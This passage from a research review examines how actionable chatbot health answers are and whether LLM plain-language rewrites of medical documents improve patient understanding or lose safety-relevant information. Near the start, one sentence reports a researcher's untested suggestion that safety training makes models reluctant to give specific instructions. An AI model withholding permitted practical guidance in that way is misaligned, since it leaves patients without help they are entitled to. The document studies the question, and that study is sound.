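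| Eating and drinking with braces or aligners (Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan) | ChatGPT free and Plus, Gemini free and Pro; May 2026 | 100% | 100% |

The figures for mpox and the actionability scores for peripheral artery disease are means, and most of the others are medians. Medians don't show some of the variation. In the orthodontic study, ChatGPT Plus and Gemini Pro both had a median actionability of 100%, but their means were 99.6% and 65.8%.

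In most of these studies, chatbot answers score acceptably on understandability but much lower on actionability. Many researchers conclude that chatbots explain diseases well but fail to tell people what to do. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models reluctant to give specific instructions, though they cannot test this with their data. Before looking for causes in the models, we should check whether low actionability scores really mean that chatbots fail to tell people what to do.

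### Did the question call for action?

Yang and colleagues took their 25 questions from popular Google searches. Only three mention treatment or testing, and the others include "When is world prematurity day" and "Birth asphyxia definition". The correct answer to the World Prematurity Day question is a date, which should score zero for actionability but leaves no reader worse off.

In the orthodontic study, by contrast, all 40 questions concerned what to eat or drink, so they would be difficult to answer without recommending something. Actionability also varied by question type within a single study. *Challenges of using generative AI for patient education in chronic heart failure* reports a median actionability of 20% across all questions on five platforms, but 40% for questions about daily management and prevention. The paper attributes this difference to models usually answering the question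 they receive and rarely adding practical advice when someone asks how a disease works.

But the questions only partly explain the low actionability scores. Even 40% is low for questions about daily management, and a general question can still have a practical answer. Ito and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with "Please tell me about mpox", using three different names for the disease, and searched Google for the same names. Of the 119 web pages, 83% clearly identified an action the reader could take and 66% addressed the reader directly when describing it. Of GPT-4o's 30 answers, 27% identified an action and none addressed the reader directly. Three quarters of the web pages came from government bodies, which evidently assumed that people looking up an infectious disease also want to know how to avoid it.

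Some chatbots also clearly fail on questions that do call for action. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan found that answers about sticky and chewy foods, which can pull brackets off the teeth, had a mean actionability of only 44% for free ChatGPT and 48% for Gemini Pro, against 100% for ChatGPT Plus. The weaker answers tended to call a food "generally acceptable" without saying how or how often to eat it.

### Checklists and pictures

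Chatbots that reply in text almost automatically lose points on items about visual aids. *Quality assessment of patient-facing urologic telesurgery content using validated tools* found that ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.5 averaged 3.5% on the understandability item about visual aids, while they scored 100% on several others. Both chatbots still scored above the 70% threshold for understandability overall, because that scale has many other items. The actionability scale has only seven items, and usually fewer apply, so each lost point lowers the score more.

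If five items apply, as in the blood-thinner example, an answer with no checklist and no picture cannot score more than 60%, however good its instructions are, so scores near 60% are ambiguous. In the diabetes study, Claude 4.0 averaged exactly 60% for actionability with a standard deviation of zero, so all 124 answers received the same score. It seems unlikely that answers to so many different questions were equally practical. A score of 60% fits three items out of five and ERNIE Bot's 75% fits three out of four, so much of the gap between the models may come from one item that raters excluded for ERNIE Bot. Huang and colleagues instead attribute ERNIE Bot's lead to better practical guidance, perhaps because it was trained on Chinese material.

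The ceiling cannot explain scores close to zero. For mpox, the published averages exactly match a scale of five applicable items, so GPT-4o's 5.3% means that eight of its 30 answers met one item each and the other 22 met none. Hardly any web pages provided a checklist or helpful pictures either, and only three of the 119 reached 70%. Without those two items, the web pages rise from 37% to 61% and GPT-4o only from 5% to 9%, so the gap between them widens on the fairer scale.

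*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* uses criteria better suited to text. It scores answers about painful diabetic nerve damage on seven points, including the order or timing of actions, what to monitor, when and from whom to seek help, and which warning signs are urgent. The reviewers had a list, fixed before scoring, of the points that applied to each of the 60 questions, so nobody could change a score by excluding a point afterwards. Under these criteria, an answer to the man with black stools would get credit for telling him to go now and when to call an ambulance, while the PEMAT has no separate item for either.

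### Who scores the answers, and how

Clinicians and researchers scored the answers in these studies. They know what "seek medical attention" involves and may consider it a clear step, but a patient would want to know whether it means a phone call or a trip to hospital. Experts can also be too strict, for instance by marking down a short answer that a patient would find sufficient.

How closely the experts agree varies between studies. Hang and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.85 for actionability, where 1 is perfect agreement, but Ito and colleagues report only 0.43. Xu and colleagues took their scores of 80% for GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek from one senior emergency physician, having discarded another rater's scores because that rater had used the wrong scale on a different instrument. A second physician's actionability ratings agreed well with the ones they used, at 0.85, which makes the result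 more credible.

All the studies in the table also scored single answers, although people can ask a chatbot follow-up questions such as "So what should I do?" and often will. This put VERA at a particular disadvantage, because Cherif and colleagues designed it to give short answers and let the patient ask for more, but it was marked down for details missing from its first answer. VERA might do better in a longer conversation. But a patient who feels reassured may never ask for more, so the first answer still matters a great deal.

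### Are newer models better?

The two lowest rows of scores come from 2024 models and the two highest from tests in 2026. This may reflect progress, but the topics changed along with the models. *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* found a median understandability of 91.7% and a median actionability of 0% across five chatbots, including the fairly recent ChatGPT 5.2. It reports that answers commonly lacked checklists, steps and instructions to the patient.

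Comparisons within one study are more informative, because every model receives the same questions. Hang and colleagues found a median actionability of 67% for DeepSeek, 60% for ChatGPT and 50% for Doubao, though they asked in English and most of Doubao's users speak Chinese. Paid versions do not reliably score higher. ChatGPT Plus clearly beat free ChatGPT on orthodontic questions, but *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions* reported 22.7% for the paid version of ChatGPT and 44.0% for the free one. The paid versions in the Spanish study gave longer answers, but the extra length evidently did not make them more practical.

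Easy reading and practical advice do not reliably go together either, so shortening words and sentences will not necessarily produce better instructions. VERA had the simplest text in its study, but its mean actionability was 35%, compared with 45% for Gemini. None of the differences between pairs of chatbots was statistically significant. GPT-5.6 wrote the hardest text about pulmonary contusion and shared the top score for actionability. In *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, Ispir, Aslan and Akay (2026) put 33 Turkish dental questions to four chatbots in February 2026. Gemini's answers were the most actionable and the hardest to read.

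On balance, chatbots fail to tell people what to do only in some cases. GPT-4o clearly failed on general questions about mpox in 2024, and some chatbots still gave vague advice about sticky foods in 2026. But many of the low actionability scores come from questions that needed no action or from criteria that a text answer could hardly meet, and recent models can score well when the question is practical.

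### Which action does the answer recommend?

A high actionability score does not mean that the advice is right, because a text can score points on the PEMAT for identifying any action, right or wrong. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan therefore checked for harm separately and classed 6 of their 160 answers as potentially harmful, including one about chewing sugar-free gum with fixed braces. Xu and colleagues found at least one omission, error, invention or outdated recommendation in 9 of GPT-5.6's 20 answers, although its median actionability was 80%.

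Another approach is to record the recommended action itself. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 30 Japanese vignettes, which are short written cases that the model treats as real. Harada combined them with 60 invented people of different ages, incomes and levels of health literacy. For each case the model had to choose one of ten actions:

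| Code | Action |
|---|---|
| A0 | Wait and rest |
| A1 | Self-care, such as rest, fluids or a change of diet |
| A2 | Over-the-counter or home treatment |
| A3 | Ask a pharmacist |
| A4 | Ask family or friends |
| A5 | Look for information online |
| A6 | Phone a medical advice line |
| A7 | Book a routine appointment at a clinic |
| A8 | Go to a hospital's emergency department |
| A9 | Phone for an ambulance |

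The scale does not strictly rank actions by urgency. For example, searching online comes above asking a pharmacist but is hardly a safer choice. Harada therefore set a range of acceptable actions for each case in advance, based on Japanese research on emergency care, although no panel of clinicians confirmed these ranges. For most cases with red flags (signs of a possible emergency), only A8 and A9 were acceptable.

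The model's 1,920 answers to milder cases all fell within the acceptable range. In the 1,422 answers to red-flag cases, it under-triaged, choosing something less urgent than the condition required, between 99.7% and 100% of the time under every setting. Self-care was its most common choice for a sudden severe headache, for a swollen face with throat discomfort and for bleeding that would not stop.

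The model also had to state when to act and what to do if things got worse. In many red-flag cases it indicated that the person should act immediately but chose self-care or a home remedy as the action. A reviewer who looked only for urgent language could have passed these answers. Reducing the randomness of the output made the answers much more consistent, but the model kept making the same unsafe choices.

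These results are probably a poor guide to the advice patients get from chatbots today. The model is small and old, and, more importantly, it was prompted to behave like a lay person rather than a clinician and to avoid giving diagnoses or treatment advice. It may have been predicting what an ordinary person would do, and many people do start with rest and a painkiller. Harada interprets the failures as unsafe recommendations, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell which explanation is right.

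The method is more valuable than the result because it catches an error that the PEMAT misses. If a chatbot told the man with black stools, in short and friendly steps, to rest, drink plenty of water and call his doctor on Monday, the answer would score 60% for actionability, the same as the plain version that tells him to go to hospital. Harada's scale would code it A1 and count it as under-triage. However, the scale doesn't measure whether patients understand the advice. It would code both the clinical and the plain version A8, even though the man might not realise that "prompt ED assessment is indicated" means he should go to hospital.

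## Do people understand more when a model rewrites medical text in plain language?

The man with black stools would probably understand the plain answer better than the clinical one, but only a test with real readers can confirm that. Researchers have run many such tests, mostly with hospital documents rather than chatbot answers. A language model rewrites a text that clinicians wrote for each other, and the researchers give the two versions to lay people and ask them questions about the content. Readers of the rewritten text nearly always do better, although the improvement ranges from barely noticeable to very large.

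### What readers got right

The largest experiment also covered subjects outside medicine. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), 4,563 adults read short texts from six subject areas, including research articles from the medical database PubMed. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2024, simplified each text. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the original, the simplified version or both, and excluded anyone who had studied the subject. Each text came with two five-option multiple-choice questions, and half of the groups could look back at the text while answering.

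Other teams used documents that patients actually receive. *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recruited patients of Duke University's health system between December 2023 and February 2024. The 553 participants who completed the study each read four discharge summaries, two original and two rewritten by GPT-4. After each summary, they answered four questions about why the patient was in hospital, what happened there, which medicines the patient now takes and why a follow-up visit is necessary.

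For *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) wrote a letter for an invented patient with chronic lung disease and had GPT-4 rewrite it. In spring and summer 2023, 341 Italian-speaking adults read one of the two versions online, and 791 medical and nursing students read a longer letter that autumn. The version each person got depended on whether their age was odd or even. This is weaker than true randomisation, but it seems unlikely to produce a large difference.

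*Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) randomised 576 patients at a hospital in Mainz, Germany, to read one of five kinds of document, either as the doctor wrote it or as rewritten by ChatGPT 4.0. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer ChatGPT 5.2 with 803 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw either a brain scan report or the model's explanation of it.

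Holderried and colleagues tested readers on three German discharge letters and GPT-4's versions of them, using open questions, which are harder to answer by guessing. The 48 readers were trained patient actors, and each read both versions of one letter in random order. Doctors had chosen 24 key points per letter, such as a changed medicine or a warning sign, and the analysis covers only those that GPT-4 kept.

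Because the scales differ, the last column of the table shows how much of the possible improvement readers achieved:

Share of possible gain = (rewritten − original) ÷ (maximum − original)

In Mainz, for example, people who read the original texts got 37.8% of the answers wrong. Rewriting the texts in plain language raised the score by 20 percentage points, or 53% of the possible improvement.

| Experiment | Model and date | Measure | Original | Rewritten | Share of possible gain |
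|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidroz and colleagues, all subjects | Gemini 1.5 Flash; published 2025 | Correct answers | 44.3% | 48.2% | 7% |
| Holderried and colleagues | GPT-4; data from May to September 2024 | Key points stated in full | 38.5% | 45.7% | 12% |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4; data from December 2023 to February 2024 | Mean score out of 4 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 57% |
| Bert and colleagues, general adults | GPT-4; data from March to July 2023 | Median score out of 5 | 2 | 4 | – |
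| Bert and colleagues, students | GPT-4; data from September to November 2023 | Median score out of 6 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Stephan and colleagues | ChatGPT 4.0; data from January to June 2025 | Correct answers | 62.2% | 82.2% | 53% |
| Alarifi and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.2; published May 2026 | Mean score out of 7 | 5.61 | 5.78 | 12% |

The gain for medical text was much larger than Google's average of 3.9 points. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points on the PubMed articles, compared with 5.5 points for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for law. The overall average implies that readers of the biology and literature texts did about two points worse with the simplified versions, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

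### Why the gains vary so much

Rewriting helps most when the original is hard to read. Guidroz and colleagues found the largest gains on questions that few people could answer from the original. The biggest gain, 38 points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines scarring and emphysema. The simplified version replaced "gas exchange is impaired" with "the lungs cannot exchange gases properly". Some of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because a question that one group did badly on by chance will tend to look easier when another group answers it. But with roughly 130 readers per version, chance would not produce a 38-point difference.

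Rewriting text that is already plain improves understanding little. Bert and colleagues saw improvement on every item except the date of the next appointment, which both letters stated clearly. *Patient-Representing Population's Perceptions of GPT-Generated Versus Standard Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* also suggests this, although it measured opinions rather than test scores. It compared GPT's instructions with ones that hospital staff had already written for patients. Raters agreed that the text on when to come back to hospital was easy to understand in 86% of ratings for the GPT version and 77% for the standard one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

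Plain wording helps less when the ideas themselves are difficult. In the Mainz study, the original MRI and pathology reports were about equally hard to understand, with participants answering 53.7% of questions correctly for the MRI report and 51.3% for the pathology report. Rewriting raised the MRI score to 80.3% but the pathology score only to 61.2%, a gain that could be due to chance. Stephan and colleagues suspect that the abstract classifications in pathology are hard to put into everyday language. A patient can learn that a tumour's grade describes how abnormal the cells look under a microscope and still not know what a grade of 2 means for them.

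The instructions given to the model probably matter too. Google wanted its simplifier to lose as little information as possible, so its version of a text about the liver still names the same cell types but explains most of them. The Duke researchers asked for a detailed summary for a patient with low health literacy, and the average time spent on a summary fell from 324 seconds to 158. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds March 28, 2025* (2025), they came to prefer versions in which GPT-4 explained concepts and their implications over versions that only avoided jargon. In Turin, an Italian readability index rated GPT-4's letter for the general public slightly harder than the original (48.6 against 49.9), yet the median comprehension score doubled, so the index did not capture whatever helped those readers.

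The tiny gain in the brain scan trial is more puzzling. Readers of the original report already scored 80%, which left little room for improvement, but the rewrite produced only 12% of the possible gain. Alarifi and colleagues point out that their participants were highly educated, and 92% reported a degree. That is hard to reconcile with the 73% of the same people who scored in the range for limited health literacy on the S-TOFHLA, the reading test with 36 gaps. Participants earned 25 cents for reading the report and completing several questionnaires, so many may have hurried. Hurried reading and an easy quiz would both make the two versions look alike, so the trial is weak evidence that newer models help less.

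The participants in Google's study also came from a survey platform and had no personal reason to care about the texts, which the researchers think lowered scores in every group. The Duke and Mainz participants were patients, but they too were reading about someone else.

### Facts are easier than explanations

Half of the key points in the Tübingen study only required readers to find and state a fact, such as the name of a new medicine, and the other half required them to explain something. Readers of GPT-4's letter fully stated 51.0% of the facts and 40.2% of the explanations, compared with 44.4% and 32.4% for readers of the original. The rewrite helped about equally with both, but explanations remained harder. The differences between topics were larger.

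| Topic of the key points | Fully stated, original letter | Fully stated, GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Appointments and other follow-up | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |
| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |

Even with the plain letter, readers completely missed 24.3% of all key points and 37.3% of those about complications. The points they missed most often included which symptoms indicate low blood sugar, what to do about them, and the muscle problems that statins can cause. A man with diabetes who wakes up shaking and sweating has to connect those symptoms with a sentence he read last week, and then remember that he needs sugar. Most advice about when to seek help also requires people to recognize a symptom and remember what to do, so plain wording seems to help least with some of the information that matters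 most in an emergency.

These readers had several advantages. They were used to playing patients, they could scroll back to the letter while answering, and 63% of those whose education is known had a university degree. Holderried and colleagues expect real patients to understand less of either letter than these readers did, because illness and stress leave them less capacity for reading.

Simpler text helped even when readers could not look back at it. When Google's participants could no longer see the text, their accuracy fell by up to about 9 points with either version, but the advantage of the simplified one remained about 4 points. However, they answered within minutes of reading, and none of these experiments tested people again days later, when a patient at home might need to remember a warning sign.

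### Who gains most, and who drops out

People who start with less medical knowledge often gain more. In Turin, GPT-4's rewritten letter raised the median score from 1 to 3.5 out of 5 among people without a healthcare background, and from 3 to 4 among people with one. Lay people who read the rewritten letter therefore did at least as well as people with a healthcare background who read the original.

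At Duke, the gains were larger among Black and Hispanic participants and among people who reported little health knowledge, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news service. In a preliminary analysis that adjusted for other measures of health literacy, Black patients scored 0.63 points out of 4 lower than White patients on the original summaries and 0.22 points lower on GPT-4's versions, so rewriting removed about two thirds of the gap. The result for Hispanic patients is much less certain because they made up only 2% of the sample, or about 11 people.

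Education still affects comprehension when the text is plain, and plain text can make the effect easier to see. Among Turin readers of the original letter, education made no significant difference, probably because nearly everyone did badly. Among readers of GPT-4's letter, graduates scored higher than people who had left after middle school. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026), which includes a test with 800 patients, also links more education to better comprehension. It found that older patients understood more than younger ones with the same education, so age alone is a poor predictor of who will struggle.

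The people who might benefit most are also the most likely to be missing from the results. Of the 1,039 people who enrolled in the Duke study, 47% did not finish, and Black people and people without a bachelor's degree were more likely to drop out. The study underestimates the average benefit if those who dropped out would have gained as much as similar people who stayed, but overestimates it if they left because even the plain summaries were too demanding. Kumar and colleagues also recruited through an online patient portal, which probably favoured people with higher health literacy.

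About a quarter of participants in each of the Turin online and Mainz studies did not complete the comprehension test. In Turin, the dropout rate was almost the same for both letters, so dropouts are less likely to explain the difference in scores. Bert and colleagues calculated that the advantage of GPT-4's letter would disappear only if practically everyone who abandoned it would have scored zero and everyone who abandoned the original would have scored full marks. Stephan and colleagues did not record education, so the Mainz results cannot show whether less educated patients shared in the large average gain.

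### Feeling that you understand

Many studies ask people how well they think they understood instead of testing them. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies, most of which used OpenAI's models. On a five-point scale, patients and other lay people rated the simplified reports 4.04 for understanding on average, and the originals 2.16.

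In a Munich trial in April and May 2025, 200 cancer patients received a CT report either in its standard form or as simplified by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and checked by a radiologist. *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025) found that the odds of a better comprehension rating were about 13 times as high with the simplified report. Median reading time was two minutes for the simplified report and seven for the standard one. The paper concludes that comprehension improved, but the patients rated their own comprehension and did not take a test.

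Readers' ratings of simplified medical text can improve much more than their scores on tests of understanding. For *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people in a hospital waiting area either a brain scan report or GPT-4o's rewrite of it, in the second half of 2025. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. A *d* of 0.8 counts as large, and ratings of clarity, tone, usability and overall impression improved by 1.31 to 2.10. In the trial by Alarifi and colleagues, which tested understanding of a brain scan report, *d* was 0.12. The two studies used different reports, models and readers, so the type of measurement cannot explain the whole difference.

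Studies that measured confidence and comprehension in the same people are more informative. Participants in Google's study felt more confident and found the task easier with simplified text. Their confidence rose even for biology and literature texts, where their accuracy apparently did not improve. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor substitute for a comprehension test.

At Duke, by contrast, patients' ratings overstated how well they understood the original summaries and understated how much rewriting helped. Patients who read the originals rated their understanding at 12.6 out of 16 but answered only 1.9 of 4 questions correctly. With GPT-4's versions, the rating rose 18% to 14.9, while the test score rose 61% to 3.1.

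One reason for the mismatch is that people judge their understanding partly by how easily they can read a text, and a plain text has few unfamiliar words to alert them to a gap. The man with diabetes may find every sentence in his letter clear and rate his understanding highly without noticing that he hasn't connected shaking with low blood sugar. Ratings can also reflect relief at a friendlier tone or, when people see both versions, the contrast with a much worse original.

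In Turin, the median rating for being able to follow the instructions without further explanation rose from 2 to 4 out of 5 with GPT-4's letter. The median test score among readers of that letter was still 4 out of 5. Alabed and colleagues recommend testing whether people can answer questions about the text, summarise it or draw inferences from it. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* reports better ratings in two online experiments about treatment apps and also calls for tests of knowledge.

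Felt and tested understanding usually rise together, as they did among the 800 patients in *Multidimensional evaluation*. It is less clear whether people also feel calmer. Anxiety fell in that study, but in the brain scan trial it was almost the same with both versions (3.24 and 3.23 out of 5). People in that trial who understood more were slightly more anxious, and Alarifi and colleagues suggest that clarity may cause worry. Their randomised comparison doesn't support this, since the simplified report improved understanding a little without raising anxiety. Instead, people who read more carefully may both understand more and worry more.

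### From a rewritten document to a chatbot's answer

Simplifying a medical document is a different task from answering a patient in conversation. By the time a model simplifies a discharge letter, doctors have examined the patient, made a diagnosis and decided on treatment. A chatbot asked about a swollen calf has to work out what might be wrong from whatever the patient mentions. The tests were also easier than real life because they measured whether readers understood a text, not what they would do about their own symptoms.

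The findings apply most directly to patients who paste a report into a chatbot and ask what it means, as many already do with lab results. Such a patient might type something close to the prompt used in the brain scan trial, "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" But none of the 38 studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed looked at patients using a model on their own reports.

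Plainer wording will probably help less with other chatbot answers than it did in the Duke and Mainz studies, which compared plain language with notes that clinicians had written for each other. A chatbot usually writes for a lay reader, even when its answer scores at a university reading level, so there is less jargon to remove. The emergency department instructions may be a better comparison, and GPT's version of those had no clear advantage.

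The pattern of mistakes should carry over. Readers will probably still find it easier to pick out a medicine's name than to connect a symptom with an action, and they will still sometimes feel that they understand when they don't. In a conversation, teach-back could catch some of these mistakes, but patients also have to do more, such as piecing the advice together from several replies. The Duke researchers saw this as an argument for preparing plain summaries in advance, which also lets a clinician check them.

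Patients reading about their own bodies may concentrate harder than paid volunteers, or they may be too ill or frightened to take much in. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned randomised trials in Dresden that should help to show which effect is stronger. Neurosurgery patients will receive a medically checked plain-language version of their own documents before seeing the doctor, and the researchers will measure whether the consultation goes better.

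## What is lost when medical advice is simplified?

Plain wording helps people understand a text, but simplifying it can also remove information. A patient could correctly answer every question about what a simplified letter says and never learn that it leaves out a warning from the original. A comprehension test would reveal the omission only if it included a question about that warning.

### Five kinds of error

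The simplest error is omitting a fact. In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite CT reports from a London cancer hospital. One radiologist noticed that a summary had left out lymphangitis, an inflammation of the lymph vessels that can mean a cancer is spreading.

*Loss of precision* means that a fact is kept but stated more vaguely. *What's Going On With Me* (Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital letter that warned a patient with kidney disease against painkillers such as ibuprofen. One of GPT-4's versions mentioned only "anti-inflammatory pain medications", which doesn't help a patient who doesn't know that ibuprofen is one.

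*Lost uncertainty* means that a possibility is presented as a fact. In the 2023 study *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow*, ChatGPT misread "DD" (differential diagnosis, a list of possible explanations) and told the patient that a mass was a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, when the radiologist had only raised the possibility.

An *added claim* is a statement with no basis in the source. A radiologist in Munich noted a little fluid around a patient's heart, and the model added that this was "a common finding". That may be true, but the radiologist had offered no reassurance.

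*Distortion* changes the meaning. In another of the letters Eisinger and colleagues studied, an ultrasound showed no sign of a mass in the pancreas. GPT-4 told the patient that the pancreas had no issues, although the scan could not rule out every other disease.

### How often models make these errors

In the Munich trial, 6% of the reports that Llama 3.3 70B simplified contained factual errors, 7% left information out and 3% added information, according to the Technical University of Munich's *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (2025). Radiologists then corrected the reports.

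These rates are close to the average for simplified radiology reports. Alabed and colleagues pooled 13 studies and found some kind of error in 7.2% of reports. Only two of the studies counted clinically significant errors, which appeared in 0.9% of reports. Early ChatGPT did much worse. Reviewers in the 2023 study marked incorrect passages in 51% of its reports.

In December 2023, Eisinger and colleagues had GPT-4 write five plain-language letters for each of three invented patients. Only 3.9% of the sentences that the doctors assessed were medically wrong, but that comes to 31 errors in 15 letters, or about two per letter. Twenty-two of the 31 errors were in information that GPT-4 had added. About 11% of the sentences it added were wrong, compared with less than 2% of the rest. Some additions are unavoidable, since a patient who has never heard of sleep apnoea needs it explained, but they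 need the closest checking.

Omission rates also depend on which facts are counted. *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline* reports on 100 simplified CT reports for bowel cancer. None omitted a finding that required action, but 39% left out a minor one, such as a harmless kidney cyst. Three reports were inaccurate, including one that presented thickening left by surgery as a return of the cancer. Most patients would care more about that error than about an omitted cyst.

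When models summarise records for doctors, they seem to leave things out more often than they make things up. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 invented statements. Omissions are also harder to spot, because a reader has to know the record to notice that something is missing.

### How an exclusion flatters the plain letters

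The comprehension experiment by Holderried and colleagues used GPT-4 letters from the Tübingen project that Eisinger and colleagues describe. The plain versions omitted five of the 72 safety-relevant points in the originals, and the researchers excluded those five when comparing the two kinds of letter.

The comparison excludes questions about information that GPT-4 left out, for all participants, so it measures only how well people understood what GPT-4 kept. A patient at home also suffers from the omissions.

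The published numbers allow a rough correction. Each of the 48 readers had one case with 24 points, which makes 1,152 possible answers per type of letter. The analysis covers only 1,073 of them. Readers of the plain letter fully stated 490 points. If the 79 excluded answers count as failures, because readers can't find a point the letter leaves out, the share of points fully stated falls from 45.7% to 42.5%. The original letter stays at 38.5% if its readers did as well on the excluded points as on the others. The plain letter's advantage then shrinks from about 7 percentage points to 4. It would disappear only if readers of the original had fully stated almost every excluded point.

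Holderried and colleagues reran their analysis with all 72 points and found the same overall pattern. The plain letter therefore probably helps, though by less than the main figures suggest. The letters in the experiment were also a little more complete than usual. In the earlier study, 11 of the 72 points were missing from at least three of the five versions GPT-4 wrote, and no version contained every point.

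### How Google's simplifier trades ease against fidelity

Guidroz and colleagues tried to limit such losses by scoring them automatically. One Gemini model rates how easy a text is to read, from 1 to 10. A second breaks the original into separate claims, looks for each one in the rewritten text, and lists any claims in the rewrite that have no source in the original. It then checks for eight kinds of error, which the researchers weighted by judgement.

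| Category | Errors and their weights |
|---|---|
| Information lost | Whole claim missing (2), specificity lost (1), nuance lost (2) |
| Information added | False claim (4), off-topic claim (1) |
| Information distorted | Factual accuracy lost (4), significant loss of fidelity (3), minor loss of fidelity (1) |

The score for a text is

Score = readability − (sum of error weights ÷ 10)

The system simplifies 123 short texts with one prompt and averages the scores. Another Gemini model then rewrites the prompt to raise the average, and the cycle repeats. The researchers stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores had levelled off. They then picked one of the best prompts by hand and added four examples.

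The lung disease text from Google's comprehension trial shows how the error score works. The original opens with three claims in one sentence: "Combined pulmonary fibrosis and emphysema (CPFE) represents an increasingly recognized, progressive lung pathophysiology."

| Claim in the original | Google's plain version | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPFE is a lung disease | "a lung condition" | None | 0 |
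| Doctors increasingly recognise it | "becoming more common" | Significant loss of fidelity | 3 |
| It is progressive | "gets worse over time" | None | 0 |

A disease can be "increasingly recognized" because doctors have become better at diagnosing it, even if it is no more common. With a hypothetical readability rating of 8, subtracting 0.3 points (3 ÷ 10) for the error gives the sentence a score of 7.7. A stricter judge might treat the change as a loss of factual accuracy (7.6), and a more lenient one might treat it as a minor loss of fidelity (7.9).

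The formula's penalty for errors is small. Leaving out a whole claim lowers the score by 0.2 points, so one extra point of readability makes up for five missing claims. The penalty is also the same for every claim, whether it is the history of a drug's name or an instruction to call an ambulance. Google's published examples keep nearly all the detail of the originals, so the final prompt does not seem to have gained readability by dropping claims. But a developer who used the formula for medical advice would need a much larger penalty for leaving out a warning.

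### Finding lost information by asking questions

*INFOLOSSQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) describes each loss as a question that the simplified text leaves open. Trained annotators compared 104 summaries of medical trials with GPT-4's simplified versions. They imagined a patient who might benefit from understanding the trial and marked where useful information had gone missing or become vague. For each loss, they wrote a question that a reader of the simplified version might naturally ask, and answered it in plain language from the original summary.

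One trial found that arm exercise combined with electrical stimulation of the legs improved the function of an artery in the arm. GPT-4 wrote that the treatment improved "arm function", which sounds like stronger arms. An annotator asked how the researchers measured the effect, and the answer was by how far the artery widened.

The annotators wrote 1,000 such pairs of questions and answers. Of these, 74% concerned information that had become too vague and 26% information that had disappeared. A program that looks only for missing facts would therefore overlook most of the losses. Many of these losses would not have harmed a patient, however, since 42% concerned the trials' methods and fewer than 4% the conclusions.

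Language models missed most of the same losses. GPT-4 found 32% of them at least partly, and a system that first split the original into single facts found 43%. Some of the misses may be differences of opinion, because the human annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences had lost information.

Later methods deal with particular parts of the problem:

- *PlainQAFact* (2025) addresses added claims. It separates sentences that simplify the source from sentences that explain something new, and looks up outside medical knowledge to check them.
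- *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* (2025) looks for missing terms and has the model write the text again with those terms included. This could bring back some of the jargon that the first rewrite removed.
- Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences doctors include in their own summaries, and it flags any important ones that an AI summary lacks. In 25 test cases, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians considered meaningful. A method that asked a language model to judge importance found 3.3.

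The feedback loop uses similarity to the original to judge completeness, which is risky. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) describes a model that changed "pneumonia" to "urinary tract infection" in a sentence about antibiotics. Standard similarity scores stay high after such a change because the rest of the sentence is almost unchanged.

Lin and colleagues avoid that problem, but they trained their model on summaries that doctors wrote for other doctors. Those summaries may leave out what a patient should do when shaking and sweating at night, so a detector for patients would need different training examples.

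### Is a shorter, plainer answer less safe?

Some researchers worry mainly about lost warnings. Eisinger and colleagues consider GPT-4's letters unsuitable for patients without professional review, partly because of the omissions. Six of the 11 points missing from most versions concerned preventing complications, the topic that readers in the later experiment also found hardest. A daughter or a pharmacist can explain a difficult warning to the patient only if the letter includes it.

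The opposing argument is that a warning protects only the patients who take it in. The original Tübingen letters contained every point, but their readers completely missed 35% of the points analysed, compared with 24% for the plain letters. Even after the correction for the five points missing from the plain letters, readers of those letters probably took in more.

That favours the plain letter on average, but the average gives equal weight to a follow-up appointment and the signs of dangerously low blood sugar. A letter that conveys three more routine facts but loses one vital warning is less safe. The second argument therefore justifies leaving out the mention of the kidney cyst, but not the advice on when to call an ambulance.

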